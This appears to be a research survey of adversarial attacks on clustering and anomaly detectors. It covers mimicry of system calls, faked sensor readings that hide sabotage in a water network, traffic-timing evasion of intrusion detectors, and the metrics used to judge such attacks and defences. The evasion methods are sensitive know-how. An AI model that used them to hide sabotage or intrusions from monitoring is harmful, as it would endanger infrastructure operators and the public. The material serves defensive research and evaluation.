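But the attack had two large advantages, because the researchers altered every photograph and trained the surrogate on the collection the photographs came from. Someone who wants to keep one face out of a group may control only a few photographs in an album of thousands. The test doesn't show whether altering so few would work, or whether it would move untouched photographs. Face++ groups the photographs in an album with one another, so the altered photographs may also have affected the clusters themselves, which couldn't happen in the tests on fixed models.

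### Evasion that turns into poisoning

Fog computing places small servers close to the devices that use them. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Fog Computing Resource Provisioning Through Proactive Hardening* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) simulates a system that uses k-means to decide which server should handle each task. Every request has five features, such as the amount of computation and the longest acceptable delay. The system clusters past requests and gives each cluster a virtual machine with suitable capacity. It then sends each new request to the nearest cluster, and from time to time it recomputes the clusters with the new requests included.

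The attacker sends fake requests to find the boundaries between clusters, then alters real requests so that demanding tasks go to weak machines. Because the centres are fixed between updates, distances to them change smoothly and the attacker can use PGD. For a request r, the attack looks for the change γ that minimises

$$\|r+\gamma-\mu_{\text{target}}\|^2 - \tfrac12\,\|r+\gamma-\mu_{\text{own}}\|^2$$

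within a small ℓ2 budget. The first term pulls the request towards the centre of the target cluster and the second pushes it away from its own. When the system next updates its clusters, the altered requests become part of the data, and the evasion turns into poisoning.

In the simulation, the share of tasks that missed their deadline or had too many transmission errors rose from 6% to 38%. Salmi and Bogucka acknowledge that their data made the attack easier, because the requests were spread evenly and the clusters lay close together. With three levels for each of the five features, there were 243 clusters, so a small change could easily move a request into another cluster.

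Adversarial training brought the share of failed tasks back to 6%. This is weak evidence for the defence, because Salmi and Bogucka don't describe a new attack designed against the hardened system. Their training method also needs a probability for each cluster, which k-means doesn't produce, and they don't explain how they obtained these probabilities.

### Guarantees and the size of the evidence

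There is much less evidence about clustering than about detectors and segmenters. Most tests of k-means and hierarchical clustering used two or three clusters and at most a few thousand items, and the attacker usually had the whole dataset. The malware study used six features of each program's network traffic and added items to damage the clustering. It did not show that a malware author could hide a working program in a harmless cluster. Face++ is the only commercial service in these studies.

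Defences have received even less attention. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues knew of no countermeasure designed for clustering. They expected algorithms that use averages, such as k-means, to resist bridges better than single linkage does, but not necessarily to resist obfuscation better.

For one algorithm, convex clustering, Zheng and Li derive conditions under which a change to the data provably leaves the clusters unchanged. Convex clustering gives each item its own centre and penalises differences between centres, so that some of them coincide. Items with the same centre form a cluster.

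In Zheng and Li's example, the items are 0, 2, 10 and 14, which form the clusters {0, 2} and {10, 14}. An attacker can move the 10 anywhere between 8.8 and 22.7 without changing the clusters, if the penalty has a suitable strength. But the suitable strength depends on the altered data, which the defender doesn't know in advance. If the defender fixes the strength at 2.5, the same conditions guarantee the clusters only while the moved item stays between 9 and 19. The guarantee also assumes clearly separated clusters, and Zheng and Li note that practical problems may not meet its conditions.

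## How is an anomaly hidden from an anomaly detector?

Anomaly detectors usually learn from normal data alone because real intrusions and breakdowns are rare and the next one may not resemble any earlier one. To hide an intrusion or an act of sabotage, the attacker has to get the anomaly score below the alarm threshold while keeping the attack effective. Keeping it effective is often harder, because some changes that would lower a network attack's score would also stop the attack from working.

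### Reconstruction error

Many of these attacks target autoencoders, neural networks that learn to rebuild their own input. An autoencoder trained on normal data rebuilds normal inputs accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the anomaly score. For n sensor readings x_i and rebuilt values x̂_i, it is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

Suppose the network rebuilds three readings with errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The score is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.49)/3 = 0.17, which sets off an alarm if the threshold is 0.05. If the attacker falsifies the third reading so that its error falls to 0.2, the score drops to 0.02, below the threshold. In practice, changing one reading also changes how the network rebuilds the others, because it has learned how they vary together.

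Some attackers instead raise the scores of normal inputs, flooding operators with false alarms until the operators ignore them or raise the threshold. This is probably easier than hiding an anomaly. The score averages squared errors, so one very wrong reading among 82 can push it over the threshold, whereas hiding an anomaly may require shrinking many errors at once. False alarms can also happen without an attacker. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) reports that a change in lighting or camera position alone can make factory inspection systems score flawless products as anomalous.

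### Mimicry attacks

Researchers were studying how to hide attacks from anomaly detectors well before autoencoders became popular. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) examines detectors that monitor the programs on a single computer. A program opens files, sends data and so on by making system calls to the operating system. The detector tested in the paper, pH, learns which runs of six consecutive calls a program makes in normal use, then counts the unfamiliar runs in the program's later activity.

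An attacker can get past this by inserting extra calls. Suppose a simpler detector checks runs of two calls, and its record of normal behaviour contains open–read, read–write and write–close, but not open–write. An attack that opens a file, writes to it and closes it contains the unfamiliar pair open–write. If the attacker inserts a read of zero bytes after opening the file, every pair is familiar and the attack still changes the file.

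Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call can serve as padding of this kind. A call with an invalid argument fails and does nothing, but pH still counts it as a normal call. They put the attacker's problem in terms of two sets. A contains every sequence of calls that the detector accepts, and M contains every sequence that does the attacker's work, including all the padded versions. A mimicry attack exists exactly when

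$$A \cap M \neq \varnothing$$

Simple state machines can describe both sets, so a program can search for an overlap. In tests, the search took less than a second.

They trained pH on two days of downloads from a file server and took an existing attack that made 15 calls. The first search found no undetectable version, because three of the calls never appeared at a usable point in the server's normal behaviour. They then switched to a similarly harmful attack of eight calls, and the search found an undetectable sequence of about 135 calls, nearly all of them padding. A stricter detector related to pH also accepted the sequence with no mismatches.

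This showed that pH's model of normal behaviour was broad enough to include an attack, but Wagner and Soto never turned the sequence into a working exploit or ran it against a protected machine. They also tested only one server program on one operating system. Later detectors checked the order of the calls and other details, such as where in the program each call came from. *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis* presents a way to evade those additional checks.

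### False readings in a water system

An attacker who disrupts an industrial plant can hide the disruption by faking sensor readings. The Stuxnet malware, for example, slowed down nuclear centrifuges while faking the readings that would have revealed it. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) studies how well this works against an autoencoder that monitors a water network. The attacker has already disturbed the pumps or valves, and now alters the sensor readings on their way to the control room.

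The detector's threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the reconstruction error on normal data. With one reading a second, about 432 normal readings a day would exceed it, so the detector averages the error over a window of recent readings before it raises an alarm.

Water networks spread over many kilometres, and an attacker who has broken into one pumping station may control only the sensors there. The false readings also have to agree with the true ones from everywhere else. Erba and colleagues compared three ways to produce them:

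- In a replay attack, the attacker sends readings recorded at the same time on an earlier day. This requires no knowledge of the detector.
- The white-box attacker knows the model and its threshold. The attack finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error, tries values from that sensor's normal range and keeps the one that lowers the score most. It then repeats this until the score is below the threshold or it runs out of attempts.
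- The black-box attacker knows only that the detector relies on reconstruction. The attacker trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal readings, passes the anomalous readings through it and sends on the rebuilt version. Because this autoencoder has only learned to produce normal readings, its output looks more normal than its input.

The black-box attacker never queries the detector, since a failed trial could raise the alarm. The attack also corrects physically impossible output. A pump can't be 40% on, so the attack rounds its status to on or off and sets its speed to zero if the pump is off.

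The first dataset came from a simulated network with 43 sensors. It contains readings taken every 15 minutes over a year of normal operation, plus 14 acts of sabotage. The second came from WADI, a water distribution testbed in Singapore with real tanks, pumps and valves. It contains readings from 82 sensors, taken every second over 14 days of normal operation, plus 15 acts of sabotage. The table gives the detector's recall, the share of time steps during sabotage that it flagged. The detector's false-alarm rate was about 1% on both datasets.

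| Data | Sensors altered | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | All 43 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Simulation | 20 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Simulation | 4 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Simulation | Those on one controller | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI | All 82 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI | 20 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
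| WADI | 4 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI | Those on one controller | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Replay works very well if the attacker controls every sensor, but it can backfire if they control only some. For example, if the attacker replays yesterday's rising tank level while today's true flow readings show no water entering, the combination is more anomalous than the sabotage alone. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay raises more alarms unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the sensors. Their own results are less clear-cut, because replaying 70 of WADI's 82 sensors (85%) still lowered recall to 0.55.

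The rows for 20 and 4 sensors overstate how well the white-box and black-box attackers would do, because for each act of sabotage Erba and colleagues let them alter the sensors that had mattered most when they could alter all of them. In the more realistic one-controller rows, the white-box attack still lowered recall on WADI to 0.12. The black-box attacker in those rows can read every sensor but alter only some. When that attacker was also limited to reading one controller's sensors, recall was 0.39 in the simulation and 0.45 on WADI.

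The black-box attack also worked on detectors that used a different kind of network from the attacker's. In the simulation, when the attacker controlled all the sensors, the attack lowered the recall of a detector based on a recurrent network from 0.63 to 0.12, and of one based on a convolutional network from 0.67 to 0.18. With only a quarter of the normal recordings, it lowered the original detector's recall to 0.16, almost as low as with all of them.

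An attack on a running plant must produce each false reading before the next one is due. On the WADI data, the white-box attack took 0.6 seconds on average and the black-box attack took 5 milliseconds.

Erba and colleagues then installed the detector on the WADI testbed. They recorded 15 hours of normal operation and ran the detector for another seven hours. It raised two false alarms in that time, each lasting ten minutes. Then they tampered with the equipment in five ways, for between 1 and 22 minutes at a time. The detector caught four of the five without concealment, and none when they hid the tampering with either evasion attack. The test was small and favoured the attacker, who could alter every reading. The researchers also simulated the falsified readings instead of breaking into the plant's network to send them.

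### Feature vectors and real traffic

A saboteur who falsifies sensor readings can leave the sabotage itself unchanged, but a network intruder has less freedom because the traffic the detector examines also carries out the attack. The detector normally reduces that traffic to features such as the number of packets, their average size and the time between them. Many researchers alter this list of numbers, the feature vector, without producing any packets. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a white-box attack of this kind on Kitsune, a detector that divides the features among several autoencoders and feeds their errors into another autoencoder.

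Real traffic may not be able to produce the altered feature values. Say a connection has 10 packets totaling 5,000 bytes, for an average of 500 bytes per packet. An attack on the feature vector might raise the average to 700 without changing the packet count or the total, but no set of packets has those three values. Even if the values are consistent, the traffic they describe may no longer do any harm.

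*Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) describes an attack called IDSGAN that lowered the accuracy of several detectors from about 70% to 1%. Its designers meant it to change only features that the intrusion didn't depend on, but it also changed two that the intrusion did depend on, so the 1% doesn't show that a working intrusion would have got through. Altering real packets is harder, but the paper also describes an attack by Han and colleagues that alters the traffic itself and evaded detection more than 97% of the time in half of the cases.

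### PANDA

To use gradients, an attacker must represent traffic in a form that a neural network can process and that can be converted back into packets. *PANDA* (Swain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses images for this, and *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) describes the method in detail. Each packet becomes a row of 235 black or white pixels, one per bit, which encode the time since the previous packet, the addresses, the ports and the packet's length. A sequence of 235 packets makes a square image, and the packet details can be read back from its rows.

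The attacker trains a surrogate autoencoder on images of normal traffic and applies one step of FGSM to an image of the intrusion. A mask M limits the change to the first 32 columns, which hold the timing, so the addresses, ports and lengths stay the same. Bunzel and Siwakoti give the step as

$$x' = \Pi\big(x + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\odot M\big)$$

where L is the reconstruction error, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and Π keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

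The plus sign moves the image in the direction that increases the reconstruction error, which should make the intrusion look more anomalous. An attacker trying to hide it would subtract the step. The sign may be a misprint, but Bunzel and Siwakoti also chose ε = 0.5 as the best setting for evasion, where the reconstruction error peaked in their tests. They report that PANDA's traffic reliably evaded its surrogate and transferred to other detectors, which suggests that the original attack lowered the error. It is unclear from their account which sign Swain and colleagues used.

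Bunzel and Siwakoti, who were developing detectors for PANDA's traffic, also found that saving the altered traffic as packets removed most of the attack's effect. The altered image clearly shifted the reconstruction error in memory, but after they converted it to a packet file and read the file back, the error was almost the same as for the original intrusion. They explain that the file stores times in whole microseconds and that timestamps must move forward, which partly undoes the perturbation.

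Their formula suggests another reason for the loss of effect. With ε = 0.5, every black or white pixel that changes ends up at 0.5, a mid-grey. A packet can't store half a bit, so the conversion has to turn each grey pixel back into a 0 or a 1. The autoencoder's response to grey pixels is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to real traffic. The loss was found for this version of PANDA, and an attacker who accounted for the rounding while computing the perturbation might avoid much of it.

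### Copying the rhythm of normal traffic

*TANTRA* (2021) also changes only the timing of an attack's packets, but without using images or gradients. The attacker records normal traffic on the target network and trains a recurrent neural network to predict the gaps between packets. The attacker then sends the malicious packets with gaps that follow the same pattern. Like the black-box attack on the water system, this requires no knowledge of the detector, only a recording of data it would classify as normal.

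*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), which presents a newer timing attack on detectors for industrial networks, points out two drawbacks of TANTRA. The attacker has to obtain the recording, and TANTRA sets no limit on how far it moves packets from their original times. Long delays could ruin some attacks. If an attacker tries to overwhelm a server with 1,000 packets in a second, but normal packets arrive 50 milliseconds apart, the disguised attack takes 50 seconds and the server may cope easily. Delays matter less to an attacker who is quietly copying files.

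### Defects in factory images

Recent inspection systems can learn what a product should look like from a handful of photographs. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) attacks one such system, which has no autoencoder. DINOv2, a large pretrained network, divides each photograph into small patches and computes features for each. The system stores the patches from a few normal photographs and scores each patch of a new photograph by its distance to the most similar stored patch. The image's score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances.

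This way of scoring also makes false alarms easier to cause than misses. In an image with 1,000 patches, the score depends on the 10 most unusual, so an attacker can cause a false alarm by making any 10 patches look odd. But if a scratch covers 30 equally unusual patches, making 20 of them look normal doesn't lower the score, because the other 10 still determine it.

PGD doesn't work well on the distances themselves because a small change to the image can change which stored patch is the most similar, making the gradient too noisy to follow. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network that takes a patch's features and predicts the distance, then attacked that network's predictions, which change smoothly. Their attack lowers the scores of defective areas and raises those of normal ones at the same time. It needs white-box access and a map of where the defects are.

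With a budget of 8 and 20 steps, the attack reversed the ranking on MVTec-AD, a standard collection of product photographs, so that normal products tended to score higher than defective ones. To defend against it, Khan and Krawczyk shift the image a few pixels in several random ways and take the median score for each patch, so that the perturbation no longer lines up with the patches it was made for. They also train a second network on the stored photographs to move disturbed features back towards normal ones. Together, the two methods restored most of the separation between normal and defective products, and Khan and Krawczyk report that the defence also worked against adaptive attacks.

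Cleaning an input before scoring it may remove the defect along with the perturbation, a risk that classifiers don't face. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) describes it as quite challenging for a separate cleaning step to distinguish the two, and instead uses a single image-generating model both to clean the picture and to find the anomaly.

Adversarial training is another option, but Erba and colleagues argued that it can't apply to detectors like theirs because the defender has no anomalies to train on. *PatchGuard* (2025) avoids this problem in image inspection by creating artificial anomalies and training the detector on attacked images. This approach may be harder to use for water systems, since the artificial anomalies would have to resemble kinds of sabotage that nobody has seen yet.

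## How should an attack on an anomaly detector be judged?

Erba and colleagues judged their attack on a water system's detector by the share of time steps during sabotage that the detector still flagged. Khan and Krawczyk judged theirs, on factory photographs, by AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal input. The same attack can succeed by one such measure and fail by another.

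Suppose a detector scores three normal inputs at 1, 2 and 3 and three anomalies at 4, 5 and 6, and raises an alarm for any score above 3.5. The table shows what three attacks would do.

| Attack | Normal scores | Anomaly scores | AUROC | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Lower each anomaly by 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.78 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
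| Also raise each normal input by 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.22 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Lower the anomalies to just under the threshold | 1, 2, 3 | 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The anomalies and normal inputs form nine pairs. In the second row, the anomaly scores higher in six pairs and ties in two. A tie counts as half, so AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. This moderate drop understates the damage, because the detector now misses two anomalies out of three. In the last row it misses all three, but AUROC is still perfect because it ignores the threshold. A threshold of 3.05 would separate the two groups, but the operator's threshold is 3.5.

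Random scores have an AUROC of about 0.5. A value well below that means the attack has inverted the ranking, so normal inputs tend to get higher anomaly scores than real anomalies. At zero, every anomaly scores below every normal input. The operator can't fix this by raising alarms for low scores instead, because the detector would then fail on unattacked inputs.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

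An intruder who disguises malicious traffic controls the anomalies but not other people's ordinary traffic. A one-sided test, in which the attack lowers only the scores of anomalies, represents this intruder. The opposite test, in which the attack raises only the scores of normal inputs, represents someone who wants to overwhelm the operators with false alarms.

A two-sided test tries both to hide anomalies and to cause false alarms. It could represent someone who has taken over a factory camera and wants its output to be useless, but a supplier who wants defective parts to pass inspection gains nothing from false alarms. The test makes more sense as a worst case over several attackers with different aims. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, perturbs both real and generated images. Some people want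 a fake to pass as real, and others may want a real photograph dismissed as fake.

For a score s(x), the two-sided version of PGD is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + y\,\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x s(x^{t}))\big)$$

where y is +1 for a normal input and −1 for an anomaly. The sign of y makes the attack raise the first kind of score and lower the second. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, use this objective with 1,000 steps and ten random starting points. Their step size α is 2.5ε/1,000, so with a budget of 8 brightness levels each step moves a pixel by 0.02 levels. A thousand steps can move it 20 levels, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16.

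If an attacker can shift any score by up to 2, a one-sided attack, which alters only the anomalies or only the normal images, can close a gap of 2 between the two groups' scores. A two-sided attack can close a gap of 4, so results from the two tests are not comparable. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues give this as one reason why their figures for some earlier defences differ from the published ones, since some of the earlier studies used one-sided attacks. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues also used a larger perturbation budget.

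When an evaluator runs several attacks, the worst case is easier to compute for AUROC than for mIoU, because the most damaging choice for one image doesn't depend on the others. The evaluator can keep the highest anomaly score that any attack achieved for each normal image and the lowest for each anomaly, then compute AUROC once. Most papers instead give separate results for each attack, which overstates robustness.

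### PatchCore and the one-class tests

In a one-class test, the evaluator takes a labelled image dataset, treats one class as normal and all the others as anomalies, and repeats this for each class. On CIFAR-10, for example, a detector might learn only from pictures of cars and then have to flag dogs and ships. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) tested a defence called COBRA this way in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*.

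The table gives AUROC figures from the RODEO and COBRA papers, in per cent, before and after the two-sided attack. MVTec-AD is the collection of product photographs that Khan and Krawczyk also used. The first three detectors had no adversarial training.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 (RODEO) | CIFAR-10, ε = 4 (COBRA) | MVTec-AD, ε = 2 (RODEO) | MVTec-AD, ε = 2 (COBRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 94.3 → 2.7 | 94.3 → 10.6 | 63.6 → 0.0 | 63.8 → 4.6 |
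| Transformaly | 98.3 → 0.0 | 98.3 → 3.7 | 87.9 → 0.0 | 88.5 → 2.2 |
| PatchCore | 68.3 → 0.0 | 68.3 → 3.9 | 99.6 → 6.5 | 99.1 → 7.2 |
| PrincipaLS | 57.7 → 23.6 | 58.3 → 33.2 | 63.8 → 24.0 | 63.6 → 24.4 |
| RODEO | 87.4 → 70.2 | – | 61.5 → 14.9 | – |
| COBRA | – | 83.7 → 62.3 | – | 89.1 → 75.1 |

PatchCore, which scores an image by how far its patches lie from stored normal ones, falls to 3.9% on CIFAR-10 in the COBRA tests and to 2.5% on ImageNet. Neither result is good evidence of how it performs under attack in its usual job, which is finding defects such as scratches and dents. Even before the attack, it scored only 68.3% at telling cars from dogs, not much better than chance. The MVTec-AD result is more relevant because a change of two brightness levels takes a nearly perfect detector to 7.2%. Adversarial training did not make PatchCore robust. *PatchGuard* reports at most 16.1% for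 an adversarially trained version with a budget of 8.

RODEO and COBRA train on artificial anomalies. RODEO looks up words close to the name of the normal class, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds phrases such as "broken screw". It then uses an image generator to alter normal pictures to match these words and phrases. COBRA distorts normal pictures, for instance by rotating them or pasting pieces in the wrong place, and discards any result that a separate model still classifies as normal.

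A detector's performance under attack depends heavily on the artificial anomalies used to train it. When RODEO was trained with random noise instead of generated images, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 under attack was 15.2%. With ordinary ImageNet photographs it was 69.3%, almost as good as with the generated images. On MVTec-AD the ImageNet photographs gave 0.0%, presumably because photographs of things like dogs are little help in detecting defects like scratched metal.

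Starting from a robust network helps anomaly detectors, as it did segmenters. In *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025), attacks cut a detector's score on CIFAR-100 from 93.6% to zero when it was built on an ordinary pretrained network, but only from 88.4% to 62.9% when it was built on an adversarially trained one.

### Results that should not be possible

An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a successful two-sided attack can't raise AUROC. In the COBRA tests, however, AUROC rose under attack from 60.7% to 84.9% on photographs of carpet and from 92.8% to 96.4% on MNIST's handwritten digits. The attack must have failed on many of these images, or something else went wrong in the measurement. Replacing the carpet figure with 60.7% would lower COBRA's MVTec-AD average only from 75.1% to 73.5%, but an attack that fails so badly on carpet may also be weaker than it should be on the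 other products.

Agreement between papers can also be misleading. *Killing it with Zero-Shot* and the COBRA paper report the same scores under attack on CIFAR-100 for six detectors, to one decimal place, including 4.3% for PatchCore, even though one describes an attack of 100 steps and the other 1,000. The later table probably repeats earlier measurements, in which case the two papers are not independent evidence.

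### The few-shot defence

The table gives AUROC in per cent with and without Khan and Krawczyk's defence, which combines random shifts of the image with a network that repairs its features. The detector had four reference photographs of each product, and the attack's budget was 8. VisA and MPDD are two more collections of product photographs.

| Dataset | Undefended, clean | Undefended, PGD | Defended, clean | Defended, FGSM | Defended, PGD | Defended, adaptive attack |
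|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.5 | 25.8 | 97.7 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 67.1 |
| VisA | 91.2 | 24.9 | 89.5 | 73.3 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| MPDD | 78.7 | 32.1 | 76.3 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 55.4 |

The adaptive attack averages its gradient over ten random shifts, so that the perturbation works wherever the defence moves the image. It lowers the defended detector's score on MVTec-AD by another nine points, to 67.1%, which is the fairer figure to quote. On MPDD, the defended detector performs close to chance under this attack.

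On VisA, the adaptive attack does slightly less damage than ordinary PGD. An attacker who knows more should do at least as much damage, so the adaptive attack was not fully optimised there, and the detector's true robustness is at most 61.8%.

The attack may also be poorly suited to hiding defects, because it raises the scores of normal patches even in a defective photograph. That helps an attacker who wants to mislead the inspector about where the defect is. But the score for the whole image depends on its most unusual 1% of patches, wherever they are, so raising the scores of normal patches works against hiding the defect. An attack that lowered the score of every patch in a defective photograph might well lower these AUROC figures further.

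Khan and Krawczyk compare their 76.2% with COBRA's 75.1%, but COBRA's figure is for attacks with a quarter of the budget. They say they re-ran the older defences with 20 steps of PGD, but their COBRA figures exactly match the published ones for 1,000 steps. The comparison is also between a frozen network trained on a huge image collection and a small one trained from scratch.

### Thresholds and false alarms

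AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Suppose one detector scores 90% of anomalies above every normal input and the other 10% below every normal input. A second detector scores every anomaly above 90% of normal inputs and below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.9, but the first catches 90% of anomalies with no false alarms, while the second catches none until the operator accepts false alarms on 10% of normal inputs.

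An operator usually sets the threshold at a percentile of the scores on normal data. The detector in the PANDA study, for example, uses the 95th percentile of the errors on its training data, so about 5% of normal inputs will set off an alarm. The rate may be higher on new data, because a network tends to reconstruct its training data better.

The evaluator has to fix the threshold before the attack. In the six-score example, an evaluator who chose a new threshold of 1.5 after seeing the attacked scores could report that the detector still caught all three anomalies, with two false alarms. A real operator doesn't know which inputs an attacker has altered, so they can't make this adjustment.

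False alarms matter more when anomalies are rare. If one input in 10,000 is an anomaly, a detector that catches 99% of anomalies and raises false alarms on 1% of normal inputs will produce about 100 false alarms for every anomaly it catches. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, because it would be the same if half of all inputs were anomalies.

The same problem affects maps of defect locations, because 97% to 99% of the pixels in these product photographs are normal. Khan and Krawczyk therefore prefer the PRO measure, which averages over defective regions so that a small scratch counts as much as a large dent. On the same attacked MVTec-AD images, their defended detector scored 81.0% on pixel-level AUROC and 64.4% on PRO.

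### Point adjustment

In time series, such as readings from a pump, an anomaly usually lasts for many time steps. Researchers often report F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of anomalous time steps that the detector flags, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of normal steps it flags. Many studies first apply point adjustment, which counts every step of an anomaly as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. According to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), the reasoning is that one alarm is enough for a human operator to look at the data and find the rest.

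Point adjustment can inflate scores because long anomalies are easy to hit by chance. Suppose a series has 1,000 steps, 100 of which belong to one anomaly, and a detector flags 5% of steps at random. It will typically flag 5 anomalous steps and 45 normal ones, for an F1 of 10/150, or 0.07. The chance that it hits the anomaly at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Point adjustment then counts all 100 anomalous steps as detected, and F1 rises to 200/245, or 0.82.

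Kim and colleagues showed this on real data in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021). With point adjustment, random scores matched the best published methods, reaching an F1 of 0.80 to 0.97, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 without it. They proposed adjusting an anomaly only if the detector flags at least K% of it. With K at 20, the random detector in the example would still score 0.07.

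Other remedies keep the idea that one alarm can be enough:

- *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) counts each anomaly as one event, however long it lasts. A detector that finds one long anomaly and raises two false alarms then has a precision of 1/3, where point adjustment could give it 0.8.
- A delay limit gives credit only if the alarm comes within the first few steps of the anomaly.
- The composite F-score counts recall by event and precision by time step. The random detector would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, for a score of 0.18.

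Point adjustment can also mislead in the other direction, by understating an attack's effect. If an attacker hides 99 of an anomaly's 100 steps, adjusted recall is still perfect and the attack appears to have done nothing. That may be the right conclusion if the attacker is a saboteur, since a single alarm could bring an engineer to the pump.

Recall by time step has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show how many acts of sabotage the detector caught. Erba and colleagues' white-box attack, limited to the sensors on one controller, lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.12 over 15 acts of sabotage. The detector could have caught two acts and missed the other thirteen completely, or it could have flagged an eighth of the steps in every act. Their smaller test on the real water system is easier to interpret because they counted how many acts the detector caught.

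### Do the newer measures resist random scores?

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested several measures proposed to replace point adjustment, using random scores and other signals that contain no information about the anomaly. The main test used 250 series, each with one anomaly that typically filled 0.34% of the series. A measure failed on a series if the uninformative scores reached at least 90% of the best result from six real detectors.

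The table shows how often this happened when Lyu counted a single attempt, the best of 10 and the best of 41. Affiliation F1 gives credit for alarms close in time to an anomaly. The area under the precision–recall curve is much the same as the average precision used for object detectors.

| Measure | Typical score of one uninformative attempt | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
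| Affiliation F1 | 0.68 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC over time steps | 0.50 | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Precision–recall area | 0.006 | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Point adjustment with K = 50% | 0.02 | 2% | 8% | 14% |

None of the replacement metrics fails badly on a single attempt that wasn't picked from several. AUROC becomes unreliable over many attempts because each series has only one short anomaly. A random signal that happens to be high during the anomaly gets an excellent AUROC, and at least one of 41 signals often does. Precision stays low even then, because the signal is also high in many other places. Affiliation F1 is lenient, giving nearly full credit to an alarm that is off by four times the length of the anomaly.

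Precision–recall measures mostly kept their advantage on other datasets. On NAB, however, a smoothed version of the area under the precision–recall curve failed on 25% of series when the best of 41 attempts was used.

Correcting such scores for chance, as adjusted mutual information does for clustering, can make them easier to interpret. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies the same correction to detectors. It subtracts the expected score of a random detector, then divides by the largest possible gain over that score. If a random detector is expected to score 0.68, a detector that scores 0.84 has made half of the possible improvement, since (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

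An attacker with white-box access can try ten starting points and use the best, so an evaluation should do the same. But a defender who trains ten detectors and reports only the one that did best on the test is taking advantage of luck.

### Is the altered input still an attack?

A low anomaly score doesn't show that an attack succeeded if the alteration removed the anomaly. An attack that can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels could erase a scratch that differs from the surrounding metal by only 6, and the detector would then be right to pass the picture. For network traffic, someone has to send the altered packets and confirm that the intrusion still works.

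Validity matters for defences as well, because a detector may catch an attack by noticing something that could never occur in practice.

### Catching 99.7% of attacked windows

Bunzel and Siwakoti built two detectors to catch traffic altered by PANDA, the attack that turns packets into images and changes their timing. The first looks at where the autoencoder's reconstruction error falls. It computes

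$$S = \frac{\text{error in the 32 timing columns}}{\text{error in all 235 columns}}$$

and raises an alarm if S is at least 0.160. Evenly spread error would give 32/235, or 0.136. Traffic from internet-connected cameras scored about 0.037 before the attack and 0.32 after it, an easy gap to see. For ARP spoofing, a way of impersonating another device on a local network, the scores were about 0.12 and 0.19.

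The detector caught 99.7% of 39,058 attacked windows (blocks of 235 packets), missing 111. It raised two false alarms on 39,058 clean windows. But in two settings, port scanning and service detection on a smart light bulb, it caught only 28% and 24% of attacked windows.

The detector missed at least 72% of the windows in each of the two settings and 111 windows overall, so the two settings together contain at most about 154 windows, or 0.4% of the total. The 99.7% is therefore almost no evidence of how well the detector works on the light bulb. An attacker who can choose which device to go through will choose the one where the detector fails.

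The two false alarms must be interpreted with the same care. The test used equal numbers of clean and attacked windows, which is convenient but unlike any real network. If one window in 10,000 were attacked, then out of ten million windows the detector would catch 997 of the 1,000 attacked ones and raise about 512 false alarms. About a third of its alarms would be false, compared with almost none in the test. The false alarm rate could also easily be off by a factor of three, because it is estimated from only two events.

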